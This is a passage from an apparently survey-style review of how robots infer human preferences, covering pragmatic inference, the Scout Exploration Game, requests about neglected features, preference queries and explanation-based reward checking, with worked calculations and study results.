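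If the user may be teaching, the robot can read the user's behaviour literally or pragmatically. A *literal* reading assumes that the user does what is best for the task. A *pragmatic* reading also considers what the user could have done instead and what the robot would have learned from it. For example, Yuan and colleagues point out that someone who says they like their coffee warm probably doesn't like it hot, since otherwise they would have said "hot".

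*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) built this kind of reasoning into the cooperative game. In its simulated kitchen, a person wants to make soup, but the robot initially believes the person wants salad. Both recipes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. The salad also needs spinach, and the soup needs the tomatoes puréed, which only the robot can do.

In the second turn, the person waits. A robot that reads this literally does not work out that they want soup. A pragmatic robot infers from the same behavior that they do, because someone who wanted salad would have used the turn to add spinach.

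With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and a person teaching it cooked the right recipe 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a person who ignored what the robot was learning. Here β again measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, the person's choices were so erratic that the figures fell to 29% and 24%. The people were simulated and behaved as the pragmatic robot assumes, so these results show how much the method could gain if that assumption is right.

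### The Scout Exploration Game

Yuan and colleagues' 2022 study, the source of the three sets of weights described earlier, applied pragmatic reading to accepted and rejected proposals. In their Scout Exploration Game, a human commander works with three simulated robot scouts. The scouts have to find a safe way across an unknown map of 20 by 20 tiles, and can see what is on a tile only when they are near it. On the way they can pursue four goals:

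- saving time;
- investigating suspicious devices, some of which may be bombs;
- exploring more of the map;
- collecting resources, in the form of gold bricks.

The goals conflict, since a detour to pick up gold takes time. Each goal has a weight, and the four weights add up to one. The commander knows the weights but can't control the scouts' moves. The scouts don't know the weights, so they start by giving each goal 0.25.

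In each round, every scout proposes a route and the commander accepts or rejects it, which gives eight possible combinations of answers. The scouts then revise their estimate of the weights. Scouts whose routes were accepted follow them as far as the map allows, while the others replan with the revised weights. Each scout may propose only once per round, because otherwise the commander could control the scouts directly by rejecting routes until the right one came up.

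### From one answer to new weights

To learn from an answer, the scouts need a model of how the commander decides. They use the noisily rational model. For each proposal, they compare the results they expect for the four goals if the team follows the proposed route with the results they expect if it doesn't. Call the difference d. The probability that the commander accepts is then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β1 × θ·d))

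Here θ is the list of weights, and θ·d is the sum of each weight times the matching difference. The model assumes the commander judges the three proposals separately.

The *first-level* update reads the answer literally. It shifts the weights in the direction that makes the answer more probable:

new θ = old θ + α g

For an acceptance, g = β1 (1 − P(accept)) d, and for a rejection, g = −β1 P(accept) d. The learning rate α sets how much one answer can change the weights. An answer that the scouts rated as likely changes the weights less than one they rated as unlikely.

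Suppose a scout proposes a shortcut with d = (0.4, −0.2, 0, −0.2), in the order of the list above. It saves time but leaves some devices uninvestigated and some gold behind. With all the weights at 0.25, the gains and losses cancel out, so θ·d is 0 and the scouts think acceptance and rejection are equally likely. If the commander accepts, then with α = 0.5 and β1 = 1, g is half d, or (0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.1), and the weights become (0.35, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20).

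The *second-level* update adds the pragmatic reading. It assumes that the commander knows how the first-level update works and tends to pick the answer that would bring the scouts' weights closest to the true ones, θ*:

q(answer) is proportional to exp(−β2 × squared distance between θ* and the weights after that answer)

The scouts don't know θ*, so they use the result of their own first-level update in its place. They then take a second step:

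2 β2 α² × (g for the answer they received − average g over all possible answers)

Each answer counts toward the average in proportion to q. In the example, a rejection would have given the weights (0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.30). The squared distance between these and the weights after acceptance is 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.06. With β2 = 1, q(accept) is therefore 1 / (1 + exp(−0.06)), or about 0.515. The average g is (0.006, −0.003, 0, −0.003), and the factor 2 β2 α² is 0.5, so the second step is about (0.097, −0.049, 0, −0.049).

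| Goal | Effect of the shortcut (d) | Weight at the start | After the first level | After the second level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving time | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.447 |
| Investigating devices | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.152 |
| Exploring the map | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Collecting resources | −0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.152 |

The weights still add up to one here because the differences in d cancel out. When the weights don't add up to one, the program replaces them with the nearest set of non-negative weights that do.

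With a single proposal, the only alternative to the commander's answer is its opposite, so the second step points the same way as the first. In this example, a pragmatic robot that assumes the commander is helpful reaches exactly the result a literal robot would reach if the commander accepted the same shortcut twice. With three proposals, the robot compares the commander's combination of answers with seven others, which can change the direction of the step as well as its size.

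In these equations, the first step shrinks as the scouts get better at predicting the commander's answer, but with one proposal the second step stays the same size however predictable the answer was. A commander who kept accepting similar shortcuts could therefore steadily increase the weight on time, even after the scouts had little left to learn from those answers.

### Choosing what to propose and how to explain it

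Yuan and colleagues chose not to have the robot select proposals only for how much it would learn from the answers. With yes-or-no questions, the most informative proposal is often one that the robot estimates the user is as likely to reject as to accept. A robot that keeps proposing plans it is unsure about looks unreliable, and its proposals don't show its current estimate of what the user wants.

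The scouts instead propose the best plan under their current weights. If the commander cares about bombs and all three routes ignore suspicious devices, the commander can see the scouts' mistake and reject the routes.

The drawback is that a robot's best plan may not reveal its mistake, as happened when the coffee robot asked about route B. This is probably less of a problem for the scouts, because they keep meeting new trade-offs as they cross the map. A robot can also say which feature it is unsure about before asking for help, as the one built by Merker and colleagues does.

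The planner supplies the content of the scouts' explanations, which includes the current weights and what the scouts expect to gain and lose by each route. The wording comes from a set of templates, each with attributes such as whether it mentions an alternative to the plan or names a target.

After every round, the commander rates how satisfying the latest proposals and explanations were. The program can't directly observe the commander's taste in explanations, and it assumes that this taste may change during the game. It updates its estimate from the ratings, then picks the template that fits best. A high rating shows that the commander liked an explanation, but the explanation may still be inaccurate.

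Some templates are shortened versions of messages that the commander has already received, so a scout that has explained a reason once can refer to it more briefly later. The researchers compare this to how many chimpanzees come to use a raised arm, originally the start of a playful blow, as an invitation to play.

### What the experiment found

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on students at two Californian universities. Each student received one of seven sets of weights and played the game as commander. They were in three groups:

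- The *proposal-only* group saw each route on the map, with a sentence saying which scout proposed it.
- The *brief-explanation* group was also told the route's main advantage, for example that it was in the top 1% of the routes considered for saving time.
- The *full-explanation* group was told, in addition, what the route would gain and cost and how the scouts' weights were changing.

The scouts planned and learned the same way in all three groups. Every two rounds, the students also estimated the scouts' current weights by moving sliders. The scouts did not use these estimates.

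The researchers measured agreement between two sets of weights by ranking the goals in each and calculating Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The analysis covered 135 people, 45 in each group.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the weights the scouts inferred and the true weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
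| Did students get better at estimating the scouts' weights? | No (p = 0.776) | Yes (p = 0.002) | Yes (p = 0.007) |
| Average length of the game in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts learned significantly more from students who received explanations. The difference appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted until the end (p < 0.001 at each of the four points tested). The four goals form six pairs. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.2 means that the scouts ordered 60% of the pairs correctly, and 0.5 means 75%. So even with full explanations, the scouts got roughly one pair in four wrong. Like the feature ranking score, this measure does not account for the sizes of the weights.

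Since the scouts' learning method never changed, the explanations must have worked by changing the students' answers. They may have done this mainly by describing the routes. Students in the proposal-only group had to work out from the map what each route would achieve, while students given a brief explanation learned its main benefit directly. That information makes it easier to accept the right routes, whether or not students understand the scouts' priorities.

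The results for full explanations fit this reading. From halfway through the game onwards, students who received them estimated the scouts' weights better than students who received brief explanations (p between 0.019 and 0.031). But the scouts learned no more from these students, and their games took about ten minutes longer. The researchers suggest that the game may have left these students too little attention to use the extra details, or that a rough understanding may have been enough to pick the best of only eight combinations of answers.

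Students' trust in the scouts did not differ significantly between the groups. The trust questions covered students' confidence in the scouts and how likely they thought a harmful outcome was. The researchers point out that the scouts were unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake and always reached their destination, so all three groups had good reason to trust them.

After removing 19 students who failed attention checks, the researchers removed another 13 as outliers because of their alignment scores, the outcome being studied. Excluding participants based on the outcome can make differences between groups look clearer than they are. The effect of explanations on the scouts' learning was probably too large to come entirely from these exclusions, but the smaller differences between brief and full explanations are less certain.

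### Whether users really teach

All the scouts used both levels of the update, so the 2022 experiment does not show whether the second level helped. The second level builds on a method that Yuan, Zhou and colleagues tested with machine and human teachers in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), and the evidence for it comes from those tests. Their learner compares the example a teacher chose with examples the teacher could have chosen instead.

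In the human study, people taught a simulated learner which tiles on a five-by-five map were good, bad or neutral. At each step, they saw the learner's current estimate and ten arrows, each showing which way to move from one tile. They picked the arrow they thought would help the learner most. Every participant taught both a literal learner and a teacher-aware one. The teacher-aware learner learned significantly more than the literal one on all five maps, but less than it did from a machine teacher whose behavior exactly matched the learner's model of a teacher.

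The advantage disappeared when the teacher picked examples at random, probably because the learner treated those random choices as meaningful. In other experiments, the learner could learn well from a teacher that always chose the least helpful example, as long as it knew the teacher was doing this. A pragmatic learner therefore depends more on understanding how its teacher chooses examples than on the teacher being helpful.

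In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked whether it is worse for a robot to assume that a person who is teaching it is acting literally, without trying to teach, or to assume that a literal person is teaching. Suppose a robot watches someone to find out whether it may walk on the grass, and knows that the pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to use either, while a person who is teaching always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

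The robot initially assigns the two rules equal probability, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot then calculates the probability that grass is forbidden as 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 67%. A pragmatic robot puts it at 100%. If the person wasn't teaching and just happened to take the pavement, the pragmatic robot has ruled out the possibility that grass is allowed, which may well be true.

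Milli and Dragan proved that reading a teaching person literally never does worse than reading a literal person pragmatically, in any game where both players receive the same payoff. The proof has two steps:

1. With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because teaching is by definition an improvement on acting literally with that robot.
2. With a literal person, a literal robot does at least as well as a pragmatic one, because it is by definition the best partner for that person.

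It follows that a literal robot with a teaching person does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. A designer who doesn't know how users will behave therefore has some reason to prefer the literal reading. The proof doesn't show how large the difference is or how likely each mistake is.

They also tested both robots on demonstrations by 60 people from the 2016 experiment by Ho and colleagues. The participants crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, and the robots had to infer which. When people had simply been doing the task, the literal robot did better, as expected. But it also did slightly better when people had been trying to teach, although that difference was not significant.

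The pragmatic robot may have done poorly partly because people vary. Of those asked to teach, only 70% fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with this mixture of people, the robot's accuracy fell to 90%, which was not enough to explain its poor result. Including the mixture in the robot's model of people did not help. Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict what people do more accurately and still be worse for working out what they want.

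The two human studies gave people different tasks, which may explain why their results appear to disagree. In the 2021 study, people could see what the learner currently believed, and they chose from ten visible options. In the earlier experiment, they planned a whole path for a learner whose beliefs they couldn't see. People plausibly teach more consistently under the 2021 conditions, which are closer to those of the scout game. If so, explaining the robot's current weights would also make it safer to read the user's answers pragmatically. A study could test this by giving literal and pragmatic robots to users with and without explanations.

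Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend pragmatic reading differently, arguing that it gives users more control over the robot even if the robot's model of them is inaccurate. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side. The other, the mixed shape, needs one at the side and one on top.

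Suppose the person wants both blocks at the side, but the robot starts by giving that shape a probability of only 20% and the mixed shape, with one block at the side and one on top, 80%. The person puts a block at the side. A literal robot treats this as the only sensible move for the side shape and one of two for the mixed shape. It raises its estimate for the side shape to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%, and puts its own block on top. If the person had started on top, the robot would have given the mixed shape an even higher probability, so it completes the wrong structure either way.

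A pragmatic robot infers that a block at the side must mean the side shape, because someone who wanted the mixed shape would have started on top, a move that can't be misunderstood. If the person is perfectly rational, the robot becomes certain after one move, whatever it believed at first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in any game where each goal has its own signal and sending the signal doesn't reduce the reward. In those games, the robot can also find the best strategy without the heavy computation that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning usually requires.

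This is a good argument against literal reading when the robot begins with a strong, mistaken belief, but it doesn't resolve Milli and Dragan's concern. A person who wants the mixed shape and isn't thinking about signals will start at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot will then build the wrong shape. A literal robot that began with the same 20% estimate would have built the right one. The pragmatic robot gives more control to users who know how it will interpret their actions, but the researchers have not yet tested how many users know this.

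### When the user misjudges what the robot believes

The second-level update assumes the commander knows what the scouts currently believe. Fisac and colleagues' method makes the same assumption about its user and treats any misjudgement as random noise. In the scout game, students who received no explanations did not get better at estimating the scouts' weights, so the assumption can fail.

In 2026, Li, Shi and colleagues dropped this assumption for the simulated person in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*. The person starts with a possibly wrong idea of the robot's beliefs and corrects it by watching what the robot does. Like Lee and colleagues' teaching robot, the person uses a particle filter, in this case with 100 guesses at what the robot believes. A guess becomes more plausible when it predicts the robot's next action well. The person then chooses actions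 to correct the beliefs the robot seems to have.

Li and colleagues compared this method with three others in a kitchen game and a grid world, averaging over ten runs. The robot learned the person's true preferences more reliably with this method, and in the larger kitchen games it also earned the most reward. They then tested different values of β, which measures how consistently the person acts, over 500 steps. At β = 0.5, the person acted so randomly that the robot's beliefs and the person's estimate of those beliefs never converged. They converged after about 260 steps at β = 1, 140 at β = 5, and 80 at β = 10.

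However, agreement about what the robot believed did not guarantee that the belief was correct. The robot estimated the person's preferences less accurately at β = 10 than at β = 5. The researchers suggest that highly rational people take fewer of the actions that teach the robot. A user can know exactly what the robot believes and still give it too little information to correct that belief.

The method is also further from use in a real robot than these results suggest. When the simulated robot updates its beliefs, it still assumes that the person knows them exactly. The particle filter makes the simulated person a better teacher, but a real user would have to estimate the robot's beliefs unaided. Even the fastest agreement took about 80 steps, whereas students in the scout game had about 16 rounds.

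### Beyond assigned weights and fixed goals

The scout game made the user's job easier than it would be at home. The researchers assigned the weights and displayed them on the screen, so students never had to work out what they wanted. The students and scouts also worked from the same four fixed goals. A user who objected to something else, such as noise, could express that only by rejecting routes, and the scouts would have adjusted their weights on the wrong goals. The researchers left testing whether closer agreement on weights improves the team's performance to later work.

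Some more recent work considers far more possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier studies of assistance games (another name for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) had around ten or fewer possible values for the hidden reward, while its own environment has about 10^400. No robot could list and update that many possibilities, so the paper combines methods for solving large games with models of human behaviour.

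*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that lets users give reasons as well as verdicts. A user names a value, such as respectfulness, and explains why particular examples of behaviour do or don't show it. A language model then suggests which features the user seems to be judging by, and others the user might consider. The user can revise their view before the system settles on a way of judging new behaviour.

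A coffee robot with this system could learn from "no, you'll wake the baby" that noise matters, even if it started without a feature for noise. The system also allows for users who haven't made up their minds, whereas the update in the scout game assumes the true weights are fixed, so a change of mind would count as evidence about what the user had wanted all along.

Researchers have also begun to study whether AI can infer people's values, though not yet with robots. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026) reports a study in which an AI system inferred the values of 20 people and showed them the results. Its estimates correlated moderately with people's own ratings (about 0.58), and 63.6% of the estimates were within one point of those ratings. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values.

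That correlation isn't comparable with the scouts' 0.5, because the tasks and measures differ and nobody had assigned these people a correct answer. When the AI's estimate differed from a person's self-rating, either could have been wrong. Seeing the AI's estimate may also change how people describe their own values, so a robot that shows users what it has inferred could influence the answers it then learns from.

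## Telling the user what the robot has not yet learned

A user who accepts or rejects proposals can correct only the mistakes that show up in them. A robot that has learned from demonstrations may also have drawn a wrong conclusion about something the user never taught it. In the example from Merker and colleagues, the coffee cup passed the laptop at varying distances, either because the person didn't mind how close it came or because they were busy keeping the cup upright. If the robot recognized that it didn't know how to treat the laptop and said so, the user could show it.

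### Unimportant or merely neglected

Inverse reinforcement learning normally treats inconsistent behaviour as a sign that a feature has little weight. Suppose two paths across the table differ only in their clearance from the laptop, with one scoring 0.5 higher, and the person takes the closer one. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the person's weight on clearance is 0 or 0.5. Under the noisily rational model with β = 5, someone with a weight of 0.5 would take the closer path about 22% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0 would take it half the time. The robot raises the probability that the weight is 0 from 50% to 69% after this demonstration, and to 92% after three like it.

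Merker and colleagues replace the single β with one for each feature:

P(trajectory) is proportional to exp(β1 w1 f1 + β2 w2 f2 + ... + βk wk fk)

Each β now measures how consistently the person attended to that feature. If β is zero for the laptop, both possibilities predict the closer path half the time, and the robot's belief correctly stays at 50%. But the demonstrations still can't show whether β or the weight was zero. More demonstrations of the same kind won't help if the person keeps concentrating on the cup.

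The setting can cause the same problem even when the person makes no mistake. If the laptop always sits at the edge of the table, no demonstration has to account for it.

### Finding the features to ask about

The robot looks for neglected features by measuring how much each one varies. Suppose that in five demonstrations the cup passes the laptop at 10, 45, 20, 60 and 30 centimetres, and tilts by 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2 degrees. The variances are 395 and 0.7, but the units differ, so the larger variance alone doesn't show that the person neglected the laptop.

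To get a fair comparison, the program simulates demonstrators attending to each possible combination of features. It records how much each feature varies when a demonstrator attends to it and when they don't. It then calculates how well each possible set of neglected features would explain the variances in the real demonstrations, and picks the most probable set. The number of sets doubles with each extra feature, so the list of features has to be short.

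A language model trims the list of candidate features by judging which ones a typical person would consider necessary for the task. In one simulation, the candidates included irrelevant distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Trimming spares users many pointless questions, but someone with an unusual concern about the fork would never be asked about it. *Masked IRL* (2025) has a language model interpret the user's instruction together with the demonstrations and mark which parts of the scene are irrelevant. That should work better for unusual preferences if the user mentions them.

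### Asking for new demonstrations

Once the robot has its diagnosis, it fills in a template saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asking to see the task again with a focus on that. A person who complies will concentrate on the laptop and may let the cup tilt. If the robot pooled the old and new demonstrations, it might conclude that spilling coffee doesn't matter much.

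It therefore assumes different attention levels for the two sets:

| | Attention to the laptop | Attention to everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | Low | High |
| New demonstrations | High | Low |

The robot then looks for the set of weights that best explains all the demonstrations under these assumptions. In simulation, a robot that chose what to ask about in this way generally learned more from up to five new demonstrations than one that asked about random features. The robot had little to gain when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because trajectories that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too.

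### How much the explanation contributed

Merker and colleagues tested the request on 12 people, who guided a real robot arm by hand as it carried a mug. Each person taught it in three ways. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without further guidance. In another, it first carried out the task as it currently understood it, which the researchers call a *rollout*. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The researchers combined each person's demonstrations with a fixed earlier set and measured how the learned reward function changed:

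| Request | Change in reward | Separate attention levels? |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 | No |
| Rollout | −0.016 | No |
| Explanation | +0.021 | Yes |
| Explanation | −0.017 | No |

A change of 0.02 is about 2% of the gap between the best and worst test trajectories. The explanation with separate attention levels did significantly better than the other two requests (p < 0.001), which made the robot slightly worse. But the last row shows that the explanation also made the robot worse when it treated all demonstrations alike. When the researchers applied the separate levels to all three requests, the explanation still did best, but not significantly (p ≥ 0.183). Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations.

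The researchers reply that this interpretation is justified only if the robot has told people what to concentrate on. That is a good argument for the new demonstrations. However, the robot can discount what the original ones show about the laptop as soon as it has its diagnosis, without telling the user anything. The experiment didn't test this discounting separately, so it may account for some of the gain.

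The explanation changed what people demonstrated. Nearly everyone who received it reported emphasising the feature the robot had named, whereas people who watched a rollout often misidentified the problem. But those who received the explanation were also less careful with the other features. When the robot asked about distance from a person, the spread in participants' distances from the laptop was 3.4 times as large as with no guidance. This probably explains why pooling the demonstrations worked so badly.

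The results were less encouraging for the named feature, distance from the laptop. The average distance barely changed, and participants varied much more than before. Merker and colleagues think people understood the request in two ways. Some demonstrated a safe working distance and ended up closer to the laptop, while others kept as far away as they could.

The template names the feature but doesn't specify what the robot has yet to learn about it. The robot could instead ask, "Should I stay as far from the laptop as possible, or is half a metre enough?" It would also need a feature that can represent the second answer. A weight on plain distance makes every extra centimetre count the same, so no weight can express that half a metre is enough.

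Explanations didn't significantly reduce participants' reported workload (p = 0.48), perhaps because participants still had to move the arm through the same task. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred the rollout and two preferred no guidance. One person who liked the rollout found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory" than to work from a description of what the robot had misunderstood.

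### Asking for a choice between two trajectories

Someone who struggled to demonstrate four things at once may struggle again when the robot asks for more demonstrations. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, published in October 2026, the same three researchers have the robot show two trajectories instead, and the user picks the better one.

The robot uses its diagnosis to set up an *informed prior*, a starting belief about the weights that depends on how well the demonstrations covered each feature:

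- For features the person demonstrated well, such as keeping the cup upright, it keeps what it learned.
- For neglected features, such as distance from the laptop, it discards what it learned and starts with no opinion.
- For irrelevant features, such as distance from the apple, it assumes a weight near zero.

The robot then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should be most informative about the weights. Since it is uncertain mainly about the laptop, it tends to pick pairs that differ in distance from the laptop. A robot that started from the unedited belief would first have to use some of its questions to correct its mistaken conclusion.

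The researchers simulated 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. The informed prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest difference was 30.8%, after four questions in a scene where the robot carried a pointed utensil past a person. The demonstrations for that case had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction the utensil pointed.

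The robot also tells the user which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it. Suppose one trajectory stays far from the laptop but tilts the cup, and the other keeps the cup upright but passes close to the laptop. A user who weighs everything might pick the second, and the robot would learn little about how much distance from the laptop they want. If the user considers only the laptop, their choice shows whether they want more distance. To account for its request, the robot sets β to zero for all the other features when it interprets the answer.

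Another 12 people tried the ordinary prior and the informed prior, each with and without an explanation. They answered ten questions in each of two tasks, one where the robot was uncertain about the laptop and one where it was uncertain about a person. The informed prior and the explanation both significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002). Used alone, they helped about equally.

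Explanations also reduced reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a 100-point scale (p = 0.002). Participants found the questions easier to answer and the purpose of the questions easier to understand, but they did not reliably rank the versions with explanations higher (p = 0.231). One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

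The researchers compared these participants with the people who had given demonstrations after an explanation in the earlier study. Choosing between trajectories was much less physically demanding than giving demonstrations (3.8 against 31.7 out of 100), as one would expect from clicking a button instead of moving a robot arm. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

### When one feature gets attention for too long

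The participant who wanted to balance the features had good reason to. In simulations with one neglected feature, robots that gave explanations learned quickly at first and then got worse as the questions continued.

This happens because answers about the laptop alone don't show how much laptop clearance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The method requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most one. As the user keeps choosing the trajectory farther from the laptop, the evidence that the laptop matters grows, and the robot raises the weight on laptop clearance. If that weight reaches 0.9, the weight on keeping the cup upright can be at most about 0.44, even if the original demonstrations suggested 0.8. The robot may then start to tilt the cup to get a little farther from the laptop.

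It would be sensible for a robot to widen the user's attention again once it had learned the basic preference. *Asking Smarter Questions* does not establish when the robot should do this, or whether changing the instructions partway through would confuse people.

The simulations and the human study also gave different results for explanations used with the ordinary prior. In simulation, the robot eventually did worse with the explanation than without one, but with real people the explanation helped after ten questions. The simulated users weighed every feature evenly when nobody directed their attention, which real people probably can't do, so the simulations may have made unguided answers look too good. Real people may also keep noticing a badly tilted cup after the robot has asked them to consider only the laptop.

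### What a question gives away

Users draw conclusions from a robot's questions even when it doesn't explain them. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) describe a robot arm that has learned to stack dishes but doesn't know how high to carry them. The most informative question may compare a low path that ends in a neat stack with a high path that leaves the dishes scattered. The answer would help the robot learn how high to carry the dishes, but the user may well think it hasn't learned to stack them.

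Their model assumes that users expect a robot's questions to resemble its current behaviour. If the robot is sure about stacking, both options should stack the dishes, and if it is unsure about height, the heights should differ. The model summarises what the robot has learned as z, a list of the average value of each feature in its behaviour and how much that value varies. It summarises a question in the same way, and assumes that

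P(question given z) is proportional to exp(−squared distance between the question's summary and z)

Suppose one option leaves the dishes at a stacking distance of 0 and the other at 1. That gives an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a robot that is sure about stacking would have 0 for both. The squared distance is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the user began by thinking the robot equally likely to be sure or as unsure as the question suggests, one such question raises the probability of "unsure" to about 62%, and three raise it to 82%. (This ignores any difference in the constants that turn the formula into probabilities.)

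A robot could choose only questions that give the user the right impression, but these may be useless to the robot. For example, both paths might stack the dishes, with one starting high and ending low and the other doing the reverse. The user can see that the robot is unsure about height, but the average height is the same in both, so the answer reveals nothing. Habibian and colleagues therefore have the robot maximise

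information the robot expects to gain + λ × the user's belief in the true z

where λ sets how much the user's understanding counts. As the robot learns, it has less information left to gain, so its questions gradually turn into demonstrations of what it knows.

In an online test, 50 people watched questions chosen only to show them what the robot had learned, and they correctly judged which preferences it had and hadn't learned (p < 0.001). The researchers then compared the combined method with purely informative questions in two studies of ten people each, using a real robot arm. In the first, participants found the combined method's questions easier to answer and more revealing, and saw no significant difference in what the robot had learned. That study was too small to rule out a modest loss in learning.

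The second study tested whether people could use what the questions revealed. The researchers secretly kept the robot from learning which cup to pick up. People who answered purely informative questions were unsure whether it had learned any of their preferences. With the combined method, they recognised that it had learned the shelf and the position but not the cup. In another task, people could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after about six with the combined method, but answered all twelve with the purely informative one.

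Knowing what a robot has learned halved the number of questions people had to answer, which is some of the most practical evidence in this area. Some participants were still unsure how to answer when one option had the right height and the other the right stacking. A sentence directing their attention would have helped with this. Such a sentence might even make the more elaborate choice of questions unnecessary, but neither group of researchers compared the two approaches.

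### Asking the user to check the reward function

Both approaches tell the user about gaps that the robot has found. A robot can also be confident and wrong, like the autonomous car that gave dogs a low weight because it had seen them only with people. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023), in *REVEALE*, present a method in which the user checks the car's reward function before the car meets a dog on its own:

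1. The user picks a familiar situation, such as a pedestrian walking two dogs, and asks the car to explain the reward it assigns there.
2. The car shows how much each feature contributes, and the user approves or rejects the explanation.
3. After a rejection, the car shows the explanation that a different candidate reward function would give, and the user says which of the two is closer to the right reasoning.
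4. The car updates its beliefs and tries again, until it passes all the tests.

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2024), in *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, give an example of an explanation that a user should reject. A car attributes 0.25 of its decision to the pedestrian, 0.15 to the dogs, 0.5 to the combination of the two, and 0.1 to other objects. A user who wants the car to stop for any dog can see that it relies too heavily on the combination, even if the user hadn't thought beforehand about a dog on its own.

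For a reward function that is a weighted sum, each ranking of two random explanations halves the range of possible weights on average, so seven rankings would rule out about 99% of it. In simulation, the robots needed far more. According to *Explanation-guided reward alignment*, the later conference version of the paper, accuracy levelled off at 64 ranked pairs for weighted sums and 256 for neural networks. Few users would rank that many. But adding more ranked trajectories stopped helping after 128 for weighted sums and 1,024 for neural networks, because the extra trajectories never included the unfamiliar situations.

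The explanation has to show whether a feature counts for or against a state. Saliency maps show only how strongly a feature matters, so a user who approves a map because it highlights the dogs may be approving a car that has learned to keep driving when it detects one. In the simulated dog-walking task, the best possible average reward was −2.00, and robots that learned only from ranked trajectories averaged −4.19. Feedback on explanations that showed whether each feature counted for or against a state raised the average to −2.01, while feedback on saliency maps lowered it to −15.6.

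These experiments used simulated feedback that was always accurate, and no people took part. In the version for weighted sums, the robot rules out any reward function that contradicts a ranking, so a single mistake by the user could eliminate the correct function. The 2024 paper lists guarantees for imperfect feedback, explanations in ordinary language, and fewer tests as future work.

### When the diagnosis is wrong or the user does not care

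In both of Merker and colleagues' user studies, the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis. In the simulations for *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot had to make its own, and it sometimes classified a well-demonstrated feature as neglected. When this happened, it discarded a good estimate and started with a worse reward function, though further questions could correct it.

The opposite mistake, failing to notice that the user neglected the laptop, is probably more dangerous, because the robot stays confident in a wrong weight and has little reason to ask about it. An explanation that directs the user's attention elsewhere makes this worse, because the robot then ignores whatever the user's answers reveal about the laptop.

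The studies also didn't test the choice between "unimportant" and "neglected" features that motivates the method. The researchers told all participants that the robot should keep the cup upright, close to the table, and away from people and from electronics or the laptop, so nobody could say that the laptop didn't matter. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether the feature matters, and request demonstrations only if it does. This seems like a clear improvement, since a one-word answer could save the user several demonstrations.

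In the October study, a simulated demonstrator supplied the original teaching, so participants weren't making up for their own neglect. In each task, the robot started with the same belief for everyone. The tests with 12 people therefore show that the result holds across people, but not whether it holds across different sets of flawed demonstrations. The simulations give some reassurance, since they varied both the starting demonstrations and the neglected features.

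Studies of this kind often assign participants an objective because it gives the experimenters a correct answer to measure against. *CRED* (2026), in which a robot chooses both the trajectories and the environments for its questions, had 25 participants and also defined the true reward by the instructions it gave them. All these methods also need a starting list of features, so a robot with no feature for noise cannot identify noise as a neglected feature.

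Habibian and colleagues let people teach a robot their own preferences, and one of the ten participants in the second study changed preferences several times. The researchers couldn't say when that person's robot was ready. A robot that assumes fixed weights could easily mistake these changes for inattention.

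## Choosing the form of explanation for each user

The people who taught Merker and colleagues' robot preferred different kinds of request, and a robot that explains itself the same way to everyone will suit some users better than others. It could instead choose an explanation for each person, but it would have to learn what suits them, probably from very little data.

### What a robot can vary

A robot can fit three aspects of an explanation to its listener:

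- The *medium* is how the explanation reaches the user. The coffee robot could speak a sentence, highlight the people on a picture of the room, or show a *decision tree*, a flowchart of yes-or-no checks that ends in an action. The medium and its layout together make up the explanation's form.
- The *level of detail* is how much the explanation covers. The robot could say that it went round to keep clear of people, or go through all twenty of its features.
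- The *content* is the kind of reason it gives, such as a weight, a goal or a belief about what someone is about to do.

A user who complains about an explanation may want only one of these changed. Someone who finds a sentence too long probably wants a shorter one, and a picture might not help.

The robot also needs a standard for judging which explanation is best. It can aim for explanations that the user likes or for ones that help the user decide well. The robots in the Scout Exploration Game chose their templates based on satisfaction ratings, so they aimed only for explanations that users liked.

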